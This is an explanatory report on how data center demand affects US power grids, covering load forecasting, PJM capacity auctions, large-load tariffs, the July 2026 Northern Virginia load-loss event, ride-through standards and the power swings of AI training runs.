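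The completion rate of power plants is a poor guide to how much of ERCOT's load queue will be built. Applying the 13% rate for plants to the queue's 438 GW gives 57 GW, which is still more than half of ERCOT's record peak. But that rate comes from two decades of power plant applications, most of which failed for reasons such as upgrade costs or the lack of a buyer for the power, and data centers have different reasons to drop out. Berkeley Lab waits at least five years before it judges a group of plant applications. Most of the requests in ERCOT's load queue are less than two years old, so nobody can yet calculate a comparable completion rate for them.

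## How do utilities plan for demand that may not arrive?

Utilities have to order transformers and plan power plants years before they learn which requests in the load queue will become working data centers. They therefore forecast how likely each project is to be built, how much power it will actually use, and how soon.

### From requests to a forecast

Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, has extensive experience with this problem. Its customers go through three contracts, which the head of its data center business described in a letter to PJM (Blackwell, 2026). A developer that controls its site and has an engineered plan first signs an engineering letter and pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when it could connect, after which the developer can walk away. A developer that goes on signs a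 construction letter, which makes it liable for whatever Dominion spends on its behalf, and Dominion reserves capacity for it. Before the site draws any power, the developer signs an electric service agreement that sets its contracted capacity and collateral.

In July 2025 Dominion had 9.8 GW under service agreements, 7.1 GW under construction letters and 30.1 GW under engineering letters, or 47 GW in all. It forecast 16.6 GW of data center demand by 2046.

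The forecast is so much lower because Dominion starts from meter readings. It has detailed records for its data centers going back to 2013. It fits growth curves to its seven largest or fastest-growing customers and to the rest as a group. The sum of those curves is the high case, and curves fitted to the whole industry at once give the low case. Dominion submits the average of the two. It compares the result with signed contracts only afterward, to check that the forecast is plausible.

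Customers use much less than they contract for. Chart data in *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) show 8,115 MW under service agreements in 2024 and 3,584 MW of billed demand, or 44% of the contracted amount. Part of the gap is temporary, because new sites take time to fill. Cloud companies typically need three to five years to reach full demand, and colocation companies, which build data centers and rent out the space, need five to seven. Part of the gap is probably permanent, because several colocation companies may request capacity in the hope of landing the same tenant, and most of them won't get it.

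The letter to PJM argues that the 16.9 GW of contracts past the engineering stage support the forecast through 2045. That holds only if customers use all the power they signed for. At the 2024 ratio of power used to power contracted, those contracts would produce about 7.5 GW of demand, roughly what Dominion expects in 2031. New sites will fill up and Dominion has twenty years to sign more customers, so the forecast isn't unreasonable, but the contracts support it less than they appear to. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Dominion expects to add 540 to 700 MW a year, and a single gigawatt AI campus could use up nearly two years of that growth.

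### Weighting requests by probability

Utilities without a decade of meter data often multiply the size of each request by a probability based on how far the request has progressed. Kahrl and Frick give the weights that California's energy commission proposed for its 2025 forecast. The table applies these weights to Dominion's contracts, though Dominion does not. It treats construction letters as California's "active applications" and engineering letters as California's "inquiries".

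| Dominion contracts, July 2025 | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service agreements, 9.8 GW | 50%: 4.9 GW | 70%: 6.9 GW | 100%: 9.8 GW |
| Construction letters, 7.1 GW | 0 | 33%: 2.3 GW | 50%: 3.6 GW |
| Engineering letters, 30.1 GW | 0 | 0 | 10%: 3.0 GW |
| Total | 4.9 GW | 9.2 GW | 16.4 GW |

The middle case depends heavily on how planners classify customers' letters. A construction letter is a binding commitment, so a planner could reasonably count it as signed. An engineering letter comes with a deposit and a controlled site, so it could count as an application. Those classifications raise the middle case from 9.2 to 21.8 GW without any change in customers' plans.

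California used the middle case to plan the statewide system and the high case for local studies. This makes sense, because across a state some projects will fail and others will replace them, while a substation built for one campus depends on that one customer.

A planner also has to estimate demand year by year. Suppose a 500 MW contract has a 70% chance of going ahead, ramps up evenly over five years and ends up using 60% of its capacity. It adds 500 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 84 MW to the forecast in its second year and 210 MW in its fifth. The site itself will draw either 300 MW or nothing in the fifth year, so the average is a good guide only when a utility has many such projects. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, had 24 possible customers of between 2 and 500 MW, so it simulated 50,000 combinations of outcomes and used the median in its forecast.

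Some regulators use a threshold instead of probabilities. Texas lets planners count a large load only once the customer has signed an interconnection agreement and made the required financial commitments. Colorado told the utility Xcel to wait for both an interconnection agreement and a service agreement. PJM combines the two approaches. Projects due within three years need a construction commitment or a service obligation, and for those three to eight years away, a utility has to show evidence of progress or accept a 50% cut to their forecast load. A strict threshold keeps speculative projects out of the forecast but leaves less time to build. If a line takes five years or more to build and a data center takes one, a utility that waits for a signed agreement will be late for nearly every customer.

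Standards also differ among utilities within PJM. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, objected that PJM was adding up requests that its member utilities had screened very differently, and that the total far exceeded national projections of data center growth. PJM has since commissioned an independent forecast. Stover and Patria (2026), of the consulting firm Charles River Associates, combine a count of individual projects with a separate estimate of the whole market to check each against the other.

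### How much generation is enough

Planners use the demand forecast to decide how much generating capacity a region should have. PJM aims for a system that would run short on no more than one day in ten years. Because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong, this requires more capacity than the expected peak demand. The surplus, as a percentage of the peak, is called the reserve margin. PJM's target is 20% for the year starting in June 2028.

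Plants of the same size can contribute different amounts to that margin. Suppose a cold snap leaves a region 1 GW short from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. A 1 GW gas plant that runs the whole time closes the gap. A 1 GW solar farm contributes almost nothing because the sun has set. A 1 GW battery with four hours of storage can cover half of the eight-hour gap. Planners therefore credit each type of plant with only the share of its full output they expect to have when the grid is closest to running short. This is its accredited capacity. Gas plants also get less than full credit because equipment freezes and fuel can run short in extreme cold. The auction figures imply an average credit of 78% across PJM's fleet.

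Data centers make planning harder because they run day and night. Their demand makes shortages longer as well as deeper, and a four-hour battery helps less in a long shortage.

Whether a region has room for new customers then comes down to one sum:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

Peak demand, reserve and supply have to be in the same units. In installed capacity, before any discount for accreditation, PJM's peak forecast for 2028/29 is about 166 GW and the 20% reserve adds 33 GW, so PJM needs about 199 GW. It secured the equivalent of about 190 GW, and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the gap at 8.7 GW. In accredited terms, PJM needs 156.0 GW and secured 149.2 GW, a gap of 6.8 GW. The accredited requirement is lower than the peak because PJM applies the 78% credit to both the requirement and the supply. Comparing the raw peak with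 accredited supply would give a shortage of about 17 GW before any reserve, but that figure is meaningless because it mixes the two units.

By the same arithmetic, a new data center that adds 1 GW to the peak raises PJM's requirement by about 0.94 GW of accredited capacity. Headroom is already negative, so the shortfall grows by the same amount.

### PJM's auctions

PJM buys most of its capacity in an auction. Plant owners offer to be available for a future June-to-May year, and PJM pays every winner the same price per megawatt per day. Suppliers pass the cost on to customers. Regulators have capped the price since the 2026/27 auction.

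| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.7% |

PJM's auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, fell about 6.5 GW short of its requirement, the first shortfall since the auction began in 2007. The July 2026 auction for 2028/29 fell short by slightly more. PJM notes that a shortfall means running the grid with thinner reserves and more risk, not that there will be blackouts.

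Supply in the latest auction appeared to grow by 3.7 GW, but PJM attributes most of this to higher accreditation and to fewer plants staying out. New plants and upgrades added only 0.5 GW. The requirement rose by 3.6 GW for much the same reason. By PJM's figures, higher forecast demand accounts for only about 1.3 GW of that.

PJM also estimated that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The total cost would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, and PJM would have obtained 77 MW more. Nearly every existing plant had already sold its capacity, so a higher price could have bought more only by persuading someone to build. PJM worries that the cap discourages new construction, but its simulation can't test this because it reuses the offers that owners made under the cap.

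*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion auction cost, or 38%, to data centers. Over four auctions, data centers account for 46% of $63.6 billion. For the previous auction, Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor assigned to data centers was for sites that had not yet been built. Households and businesses in 13 states are therefore paying billions of dollars based on a forecast.

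Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM instead. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, and spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to set its reserve requirement. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, but they share their method only with subscribers, which makes the figure hard to check. The two accounts can both be right, because when an auction is this tight, cutting either demand or the required reserve by a few gigawatts would lower the price for everyone. The shares that analysts assign to each cause can therefore add up to more than the whole bill.

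### Why new gas plants arrive late

Entirely new generation of all types contributed only 317 MW of accredited capacity to the 2028/29 auction, even though high prices should encourage new plants, most obviously gas ones. That is less than one large gas plant would provide.

Timing explains much of this. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year, compared with more than three years in its normal schedule, and no developer can build a large gas plant from scratch in that time. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by the end of 2025 they had committed most of their production through about 2028. A developer that ordered then would receive the turbine near the end of the decade and would still have to install it. The plant also has to get through the generator queue, where the median wait for plants above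 200 MW is 56 months. If a gas plant opens before 2028, its owner almost certainly reserved a turbine and a place in the queue well before the recent shortfalls.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that new plants are unappealing to investors because nobody can tell how fast data centers will grow and because PJM keeps reconsidering its market rules. A plant needs decades of revenue, which a few years of capped prices don't guarantee.

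Utilities that can charge their customers for a plant face less of this risk. Dominion's October 2026 long-range plan includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than its existing gas fleet in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). Dominion also has a local reason to build. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) shows that Dominion's zone could not import as much power as it would need in some emergencies, so spare plants in Ohio would not be enough.

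### Building too much, or too little

When a utility builds for customers who never come, everyone else pays for the idle plant, but building too little risks shortages, price spikes and long waits for new customers. Utilities have usually erred toward building too much. Kahrl and Frick suggest this is because excess capacity does a utility less political and financial harm than a shortage.

U.S. utilities overestimated demand most severely in the 1970s, when they failed to account for how much customers would cut back as prices rose. At one point their five-year forecasts were too high by about 700 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to some 130 GW of peak demand. Regulators later refused to let them recover some of the cost. In 2025, forecasters expected the national summer peak to grow by 166 GW by 2030. Kahrl and Frick calculate that even if half of that growth never appeared, the error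 would be smaller than in the 1970s. That is only mildly reassuring, and nobody yet knows how data centers will respond to higher prices.

PJM's recent shortages have shrunk quickly when forecasters revised their estimates. In January 2026, a month after an auction that fell 6.5 GW short, PJM cut its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 GW, which reduced the gap to about 2.6 GW, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). The cut, which came after PJM had already set the auction price, resulted from closer vetting of data center requests and new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy.

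PJM had planned a "backstop" purchase of 6.8 GW of new supply, with offers due between September 30 and October 21, 2026. FERC approved the plan only in part, objecting to how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM filed a revised plan on October 29, with bidding to open in March 2027. By then utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the original purchase had gone ahead on time, PJM might have committed customers to ten times the capacity it now seems to need.

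The lower forecasts could be wrong too. In January, PJM trimmed its near-term forecast but raised its long-term one, to a summer peak of about 222 GW in 2036. A region that keeps cancelling purchases because forecast demand for the next two years has fallen could be badly short of power in ten years.

### Large-load tariffs

Since demand forecasts will be wrong, regulators increasingly try to decide in advance who pays for the error. A tariff is a utility's published prices and terms for a class of customer. Kahrl and Frick cite a database of 66 tariffs and rates written for large loads as of November 2025. Utilities commonly propose contracts of 10 to 15 years with a fee for leaving early. Just over half of the tariffs set a minimum bill, typically based on 75 to 90% of contracted capacity or of an earlier peak in demand.

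The 500 MW site in the earlier example has a charge of $10 a month per kilowatt and an 85% minimum bill. Suppose it only ever uses 220 MW, the same 44% share that Dominion's customers used in 2024. Billed on use alone, it would pay $26 million a year, and the utility would have to get the rest of the money for its lines and plants from elsewhere. The minimum raises the bill to $51 million, compared with $60 million at full use. If the owner closed the site after 5 years of a 15-year contract, an exit fee equal to the remaining minimum payments would be $510 million.

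This moves most of the risk to the data center while the contract lasts, but less of it afterward. If a utility recovers the cost of a line evenly over 40 years, 62% is still outstanding when a 15-year contract ends.

Consumer and conservation groups generally want stronger protection. The Piedmont Environmental Council (PEC, 2025), a Virginia conservation group, told state regulators that data centers were now driving the size and design of Dominion's system and that the old way of setting rates no longer suited it. PEC noted that Dominion had forecast 8 GW of data center growth to regulators and, four months later, told shareholders about 40 GW in contract stages. The first figure measures demand and the second contracted capacity, but Dominion has an interest in stressing the larger one to investors. In August 2026, Virginia's regulators ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs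 directly to data centers, and they may extend this to lines farther from the site (DiGangi, 2026).

Data center companies lose flexibility under these terms. A company that signs for 15 years is guessing how much power its chips will need in the 2040s, and a colocation company pays the minimum while it is still looking for tenants. Some utilities soften the terms. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, lets a customer cut its contracted capacity by up to 20% after five years. Singling out one industry also raises a legal question. Ohio's regulators held that AEP Ohio's data center tariff was not discriminatory because the utility had shown a reasonable basis for treating data centers differently.

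Even a strict tariff covers only the costs of the utility that wrote it. A data center in Virginia that pays for all of its own lines still raises the demand forecast for all of PJM, which raises the capacity price that a household in New Jersey pays. When PJM first filed its backstop plan, it told FERC that the plan's success depended on states protecting their own retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM cannot protect those customers itself because the states set retail rates.

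## What do data centers do when the grid has a fault?

When a short circuit happens on a nearby line, many data centers switch to their own batteries and diesel generators within milliseconds, and some stay on them for hours. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia removed about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid this way, most of it within half a minute. Demand forecasts, however, assume that a data center keeps drawing power from the grid once it has connected.

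### From a short circuit to a diesel generator

A fault is a short circuit, a broken wire or another abnormal event on the grid. Current rushes into a short circuit, and the voltage drops in the surrounding area until circuit breakers at both ends of the line open. This usually takes a few 60 Hz cycles, or about 50 milliseconds. The voltage then recovers everywhere except on the dead line. Engineers call this routine event a normally cleared fault.

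Many faults end almost at once. *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* (Norouzi and Morel, 2026) gives the example of a flashover, in which electricity arcs across an insulator. Breakers that open during a fault therefore close again automatically, in case the line is sound. If it isn't, closing them recreates the short circuit, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. After a set number of attempts they lock open, and the line stays dead until a crew repairs it.

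NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a permanent fault on a 230,000-volt (230 kV) line in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. The fault began when a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed. The first voltage dip lasted 42 milliseconds. Both ends of the line reclosed half a second later, which caused a second dip. Each end then reclosed twice more at different times, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds, and nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

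Data centers protect their servers from voltage dips with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which have batteries and electronics that instantly switch the servers to battery power. A central UPS typically serves 2 to 5 MW, while smaller units in the racks serve 3 to 4 kW each. The batteries only need to last until the voltage recovers or a diesel generator starts.

How a data center returns to the grid after a voltage dip depends on its equipment. A battery UPS normally returns the servers to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel instead of a battery, and a diesel engine takes over before the flywheel slows down. Staff usually have to switch these sites back by hand. Other sites have controls that count dips. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it.

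NERC attributes most of the 2024 loss to these counters. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. If each end of the line had waited more than a minute before its next attempt to reclose, a counter with the typical setting would not have reached three. NERC advises utilities to consider this when they set reclosing schedules.

### Why lost demand raises frequency and voltage

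A sudden loss of demand leaves power plants producing more than customers use, so frequency rises until the plants cut their output. Plants already at minimum output cannot go any lower, as Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, notes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A loss on a mild night, when many plants run near their minimum, would therefore be harder to handle than the same loss on a hot afternoon.

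Voltage rises because the lines are carrying less power. A line absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current, so a line carrying 22% less current absorbs 39% less reactive power. The capacitor banks that supported the voltage under heavy load are still supplying as much reactive power as before, and the surplus pushes the voltage up. Operators have to switch the banks off, and in July 2024 Dominion's control room removed nine in seven minutes.

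High voltage can then cause more data centers to drop off the grid, because a UPS also protects servers from overvoltage. NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), a collection of presentations, includes the limits for one of the manufacturer Schneider Electric's product lines. Under the older settings, some models switch to battery at 115% of normal voltage and others at 125%. A site that was too far from the fault to react to the original dip can therefore still drop off when its neighbors do.

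### The event of July 22, 2026

PJM and Dominion presented preliminary findings two weeks later, in slides titled *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). At 7:56 a.m., one of a pair of wires on a 230 kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve holding it. Dominion says a connection overheated because its bolts had been tightened incorrectly. The company planned to finish a formal root-cause analysis in September.

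The breakers cleared the fault within two or three cycles every time, as designed. Dominion's timeline shows how the loss unfolded:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line faults, recloses immediately and opens again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end recloses separately and opens again |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes its last attempt and locks open |
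| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two reactors, which absorb reactive power, come into service |

Demand in Dominion's zone fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a loss of 3,869 MW or 22%. Demand across PJM fell 3.8%. Most of Northern Virginia's data centers are in two areas, Loudoun and Prince William, whose separate peaks total about 6,430 MW. If all the lost load was in those areas, at least 60% of their data center demand disconnected.

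Generation in PJM briefly exceeded demand by about 3.9 GW, and the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM turned down power plants and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. Protective relays and operators switched off capacitor banks, and one nearby power plant absorbed 266 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. The data centers reconnected within half an hour, at an average of about 130 MW a minute. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a network of 1.4 million sensors recorded the voltage disturbance as far away as Chicago.

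The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, which is 200 MW more than the net loss in Dominion's zone, possibly because some sites in the 2,970 MW wave had returned before the 1,099 MW left. The timing is also uncertain. PJM recorded its demand as already down by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave.

The cause of the second wave isn't settled either. PJM says high voltage from the first wave caused the second. But Dominion's timeline puts each wave within ten seconds of a reclosing attempt, and its preliminary conclusion is that the load left "during the reclosing events". Dip counters could explain that pattern without any high voltage, and both effects may have contributed. Better voltage control would help if high voltage was a cause, and changing the counters or the reclosing schedule would help if the counters were.

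### How often this happens

Two earlier events in Dominion's zone were each less than half as large but lasted longer, with the load taking more than three hours to return.

| Date | Load lost | Highest frequency | Time until load returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | about 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | more than 3 hours |
| February 17, 2025 | about 1,500 MW | not given | more than 3 hours |
| July 22, 2026 | about 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | within 30 minutes |

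Blunt and Hiller (*A New Threat to Power Grids*, 2026) count about 70 data centers in the 2024 event and about 40 in the 2025 one. In February 2026, Dominion told NERC's conference that it had seen several more events since July 2024, ranging from 500 to 1,700 MW. In most of them, the bulk of the load returned in 1 to 15 minutes.

None of these events caused blackouts, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability in July 2026. The danger is that the losses will grow along with the data centers. The 2026 loss was about two and a half times as large as the 2024 loss and raised the grid's frequency about twice as much. A single AI campus could soon match the 2024 event, since Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's peak draw at 1.5 to 1.9 GW.

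Texas has had more events, though smaller ones. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 that ERCOT identified between January 2023 and September 2025, each a loss of more than 100 MW. Sites cut their demand by 17 to 95%. According to ERCOT's presentation to the NERC conference, nearly all the Texas events involved cryptocurrency mines, but a few involved oil and gas sites or a single factory with electronic motor drives. The problem is older than the AI boom. In December 2022, a fault in West Texas cut demand by more than 1,500 MW across about 400 facilities, many of them in oil and gas.

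It isn't known how much of the load lost in Virginia was AI training. NERC found that the load lost in 2024 was all data centers, but NERC, PJM and Dominion did not break it down by use. Dominion says the two Northern Virginia areas handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, which suggests that much of the load was ordinary cloud and internet services. Better data may become available because NERC now asks planners to record whether a site does AI training, inference (running finished models for users), cryptocurrency mining or conventional computing. Training runs also make a site's power use swing during normal operation, even without a grid fault.

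### Why operators protect their equipment this way

Data center operators consider a switch to backup power a success because the servers keep running and users notice nothing. Savalia explains that switching to batteries costs the operator almost nothing, while a rack that loses power can be very costly, so operators set their equipment to switch early. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage dips, and servers cannot run for long without it. These settings did little harm when data centers were a small part of electricity demand. As the industry grew, companies copied designs from site to site, and now thousands of devices react to the same dip in the same way.

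PJM thinks the settings are too cautious. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said of the July sites that "they should not disconnect from the grid" after a normally cleared fault. Savalia instead describes the 2024 event as a coordination failure, in which utilities and data centers each designed their protection without knowing how the other's worked. He asks utilities to publish their reclosing schedules so data centers can set their counters to match. The request is reasonable, though Savalia works for one of the largest data center companies.

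Dominion's measurements suggest that data centers can often stay connected during a fault. Some of the 51 data centers it meters rode through faults without switching any load to backup power, no matter how close the faults were. Others behaved differently despite having the same owner and similar voltage dips. Distance from the fault and the depth of the dip therefore can't fully explain the difference, and settings and design must account for much of it.

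Physics limits how deep a voltage dip a site can ride through on grid power alone. Norouzi and Morel, who work for the data center developer Lancium, model a site that draws more current and supplies reactive power to keep normal voltage and full power inside while the grid's voltage falls. By their equations, the site in their main example would need about 3.7 times its normal current when the grid fell to 40% of normal voltage, and about 4.7 times at 25%, the range of the 2024 dips. Below 18%, no amount of current would be enough. They conclude that large sites need their own source of power to get through deep dips. UPS batteries already provide one, so the main difficulty is how soon a site returns to the grid afterward.

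Changing existing sites also costs money. Savalia says some changes are simple adjustments, some need new software from the manufacturer, and some are redesigns that take years. He concedes that part of the existing fleet cannot ride through faults at all.

### Ride-through curves

Ride-through means staying connected through a brief disturbance. Regulators define it with a curve of voltage against time, and a site may disconnect only if a dip is deeper or longer than the curve allows. Power plants have had such rules for years. PJM's wind and solar farms once disconnected during minor faults, much as data centers do, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

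Texas has the first such rule for data centers to take effect, known as NOGRR282. The state's utility commission approved it in July 2026 and it came into force on August 1. It covers sites of at least 75 MW where computing equipment makes up half or more of the demand. When ERCOT presented its proposal in February, these were the main requirements:

- The whole site has to stay connected for the voltages and durations on the curve. This includes the cooling equipment.
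- A site may cut its demand during a dip, but has to return to 90% of its previous level within two seconds of the grid's voltage recovering to 90% of normal.
- From 2028, when the voltage is between 50 and 80% of normal, a site may cut its demand only in proportion to the dip. Below 50%, it may cut as much as it needs to.
- The current a site draws during a dip may not exceed 125% of its normal maximum.
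- A site may not disconnect just because it has counted a certain number of dips.

The ban on counting would have dealt with the main cause of the 2024 loss. The two-second limit is harder for older equipment to meet. Schneider's traditional units wait for one second of stable voltage and then, by default, take ten seconds to bring the load back, so they would reach 90% after about ten seconds. New software for the same units can restore 90% of the load within 0.3 seconds of a short dip. The updated settings also work as a kind of ride-through curve:

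| Grid voltage, as a share of normal | What the updated UPS does |
|---|---|
| 85 to 115% | Takes all its power from the grid |
| 50 to 85% | Draws on both the grid and the battery, for at least 5 seconds |
| 15 to 50% | Runs on battery, with a fast return if the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds |
| Below 15% | Runs on battery, with a fast return if the voltage recovers within 0.25 seconds |

In the July 2024 dips, voltage fell to 25 to 40% of normal for no more than 0.066 seconds. A unit with these settings would have returned its load to the grid quickly after each dip. Schneider was describing its own products, and other manufacturers' equipment may be harder to change.

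Dominion has its own rule that customers above 50 MW must ride through six voltage dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, enough for a fault and all the reclosing attempts that follow, without moving to long-term backup power. Dominion already had this rule in February 2026, five months before the largest event, so most of the sites that left the grid were probably either older than the rule or not complying with it.

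### Does the risk limit how much load can connect?

A grid can survive losing only so much demand at once. The limit depends on the grid's size and on which power plants are running. ERCOT's grid is much smaller than the Eastern network, which includes PJM, so the same loss would raise ERCOT's frequency more.

A grid's limit on sudden load loss applies to the load that would disconnect together, not to the total load. Suppose a region can safely lose 3,000 MW at once. If a single fault would disconnect 60% of its data center load, it could host 5,000 MW of data centers. If better settings cut that share to 10%, the same limit would allow 30,000 MW, and a shortage of lines or power plants would almost certainly stop growth first. Spreading sites out also helps, because the voltage dip is deepest near the fault.

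Poor ride-through can limit new connections, but the limit rises as sites improve. NERC has asked planners to find faults that could cause too much data center load to leave the grid at once, and to work out how much more load an area can take before it becomes unstable. The results depend heavily on what planners know about each site. If a site's settings are in doubt, ERCOT tells planners to assume that it leaves the grid whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not return. All six dips in the 2024 event would have met that condition. A developer that documents its equipment's real performance could therefore get a more favorable study.

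Existing sites use up part of the allowance. ERCOT exempted data centers that were operating or had approval to draw power before November 14, 2025, and some others in advanced development. In February 2026, it had 5.7 GW of large loads operating under its connection process and another 3.1 GW approved to start. Many of those sites are probably exempt, so for years Texas will have to plan for losing some of them during faults.

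### Alerts, orders and standards

NERC's standards do not yet apply to data centers, so on September 9, 2025, it began by sending the companies that run the grid a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions and requires a reply. According to *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026), the replies showed that utilities generally had no specific procedures for modeling, testing or operating with large loads. Many were waiting for their grid operator to act.

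On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, a type that requires its board's approval. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), tells grid companies to collect data centers' UPS settings, install fault recorders and test new sites, where possible, at voltages 10% above and below normal. It also tells transmission owners to work with customers to get as much ride-through as the equipment allows. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for failing to take the actions.

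On July 16, six days before the largest event, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to submit its first mandatory standards for computational loads. NERC had already planned to finish by then, but FERC said a voluntary timetable did not provide enough certainty. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

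The draft standards that NERC (2026) circulated in August cover the connection process and modeling data, communication during operations, and coordination of protection settings. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. In November, NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

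This first set of standards does not include minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to write in 2027. Waiting makes some sense, because planners need accurate models of data centers before they can judge how strict the requirements should be. But it delays the measure that would most directly prevent another event like July's. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group has proposed using the Texas rule as the baseline, with local changes where studies support them.

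On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve PJM-specific requirements for keeping data centers connected during faults, rather than wait for the national standard. Its September draft went further than the Texas rule by including existing sites. They would have to comply by November 1, 2027, or a year after they start operating, whichever is later. If PJM found that a site was contributing to voltage collapse or another serious reliability problem, the site would have 90 days to comply.

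## What do a training run's power swings do to the grid?

A large training run makes a data center's power demand rise and fall every few seconds, even when the grid is operating normally. At the biggest sites, the swings could reach hundreds of megawatts. Power plants cannot adjust their output that fast, and swings that repeat at certain frequencies can make distant generators oscillate against each other.

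### Why training draws power unevenly

Utilities count on customers not all changing their power use at once. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) call this load diversity in *From Barrier to Bridge*. In a heat wave, millions of air conditioners run, but they switch on and off at different moments, so total demand hardly changes from one second to the next.

The chips in a training run all compute at once, drawing close to full power, then drop toward idle together while they exchange results. They also stop together when the job saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model to restart from), when a part fails, and when the run ends. Running finished models for users does not create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

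*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large production job on H100 racks. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, meaning that demand dipped and recovered once every 0.3 to 5 seconds. These swings are separate from the 60 Hz alternation of the current. The deepest dips came less often, about every 22 seconds in a trace in *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) based on the same readings.

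Published figures for the depth of the dips range from 30 to 95%, partly because they cover different things. Jensen and colleagues at Stanford write that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. In their example, an H100 sheds 80% of its power, so 50,000 of them would fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. The example covers only the chips, while cooling and much of the other equipment keep running. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses a 30% drop in the whole workload's demand.

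### The swing at a 1 GW site

Suppose one training run uses an entire site whose peak facility power is 1 GW. By Epoch AI's breakdown, GPUs use about 41% of that, or 410 MW. If they fall to 20% of full power and everything else stays constant, demand drops by 0.8 × 410 = 328 MW. The real drop would be somewhat larger, because other server parts also do less work. Shannon Miller, whose company Mainspring Energy sells generators, gives one of the higher estimates. In 董's *AI数据中心用电新难题*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Miller says that half of a 1 GW site's demand could flicker on and off every few seconds.

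Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by 10 MW. At a 1 GW site, the same 10% limit would allow 100 MW of variation, less than a third of the swing.

Power plants cannot follow these swings either. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, according to Jensen and colleagues, so it would need at least 16 minutes to match a drop that takes less than a second and soon reverses. NVIDIA says plants take between 1 and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The grid's frequency moves until they catch up.

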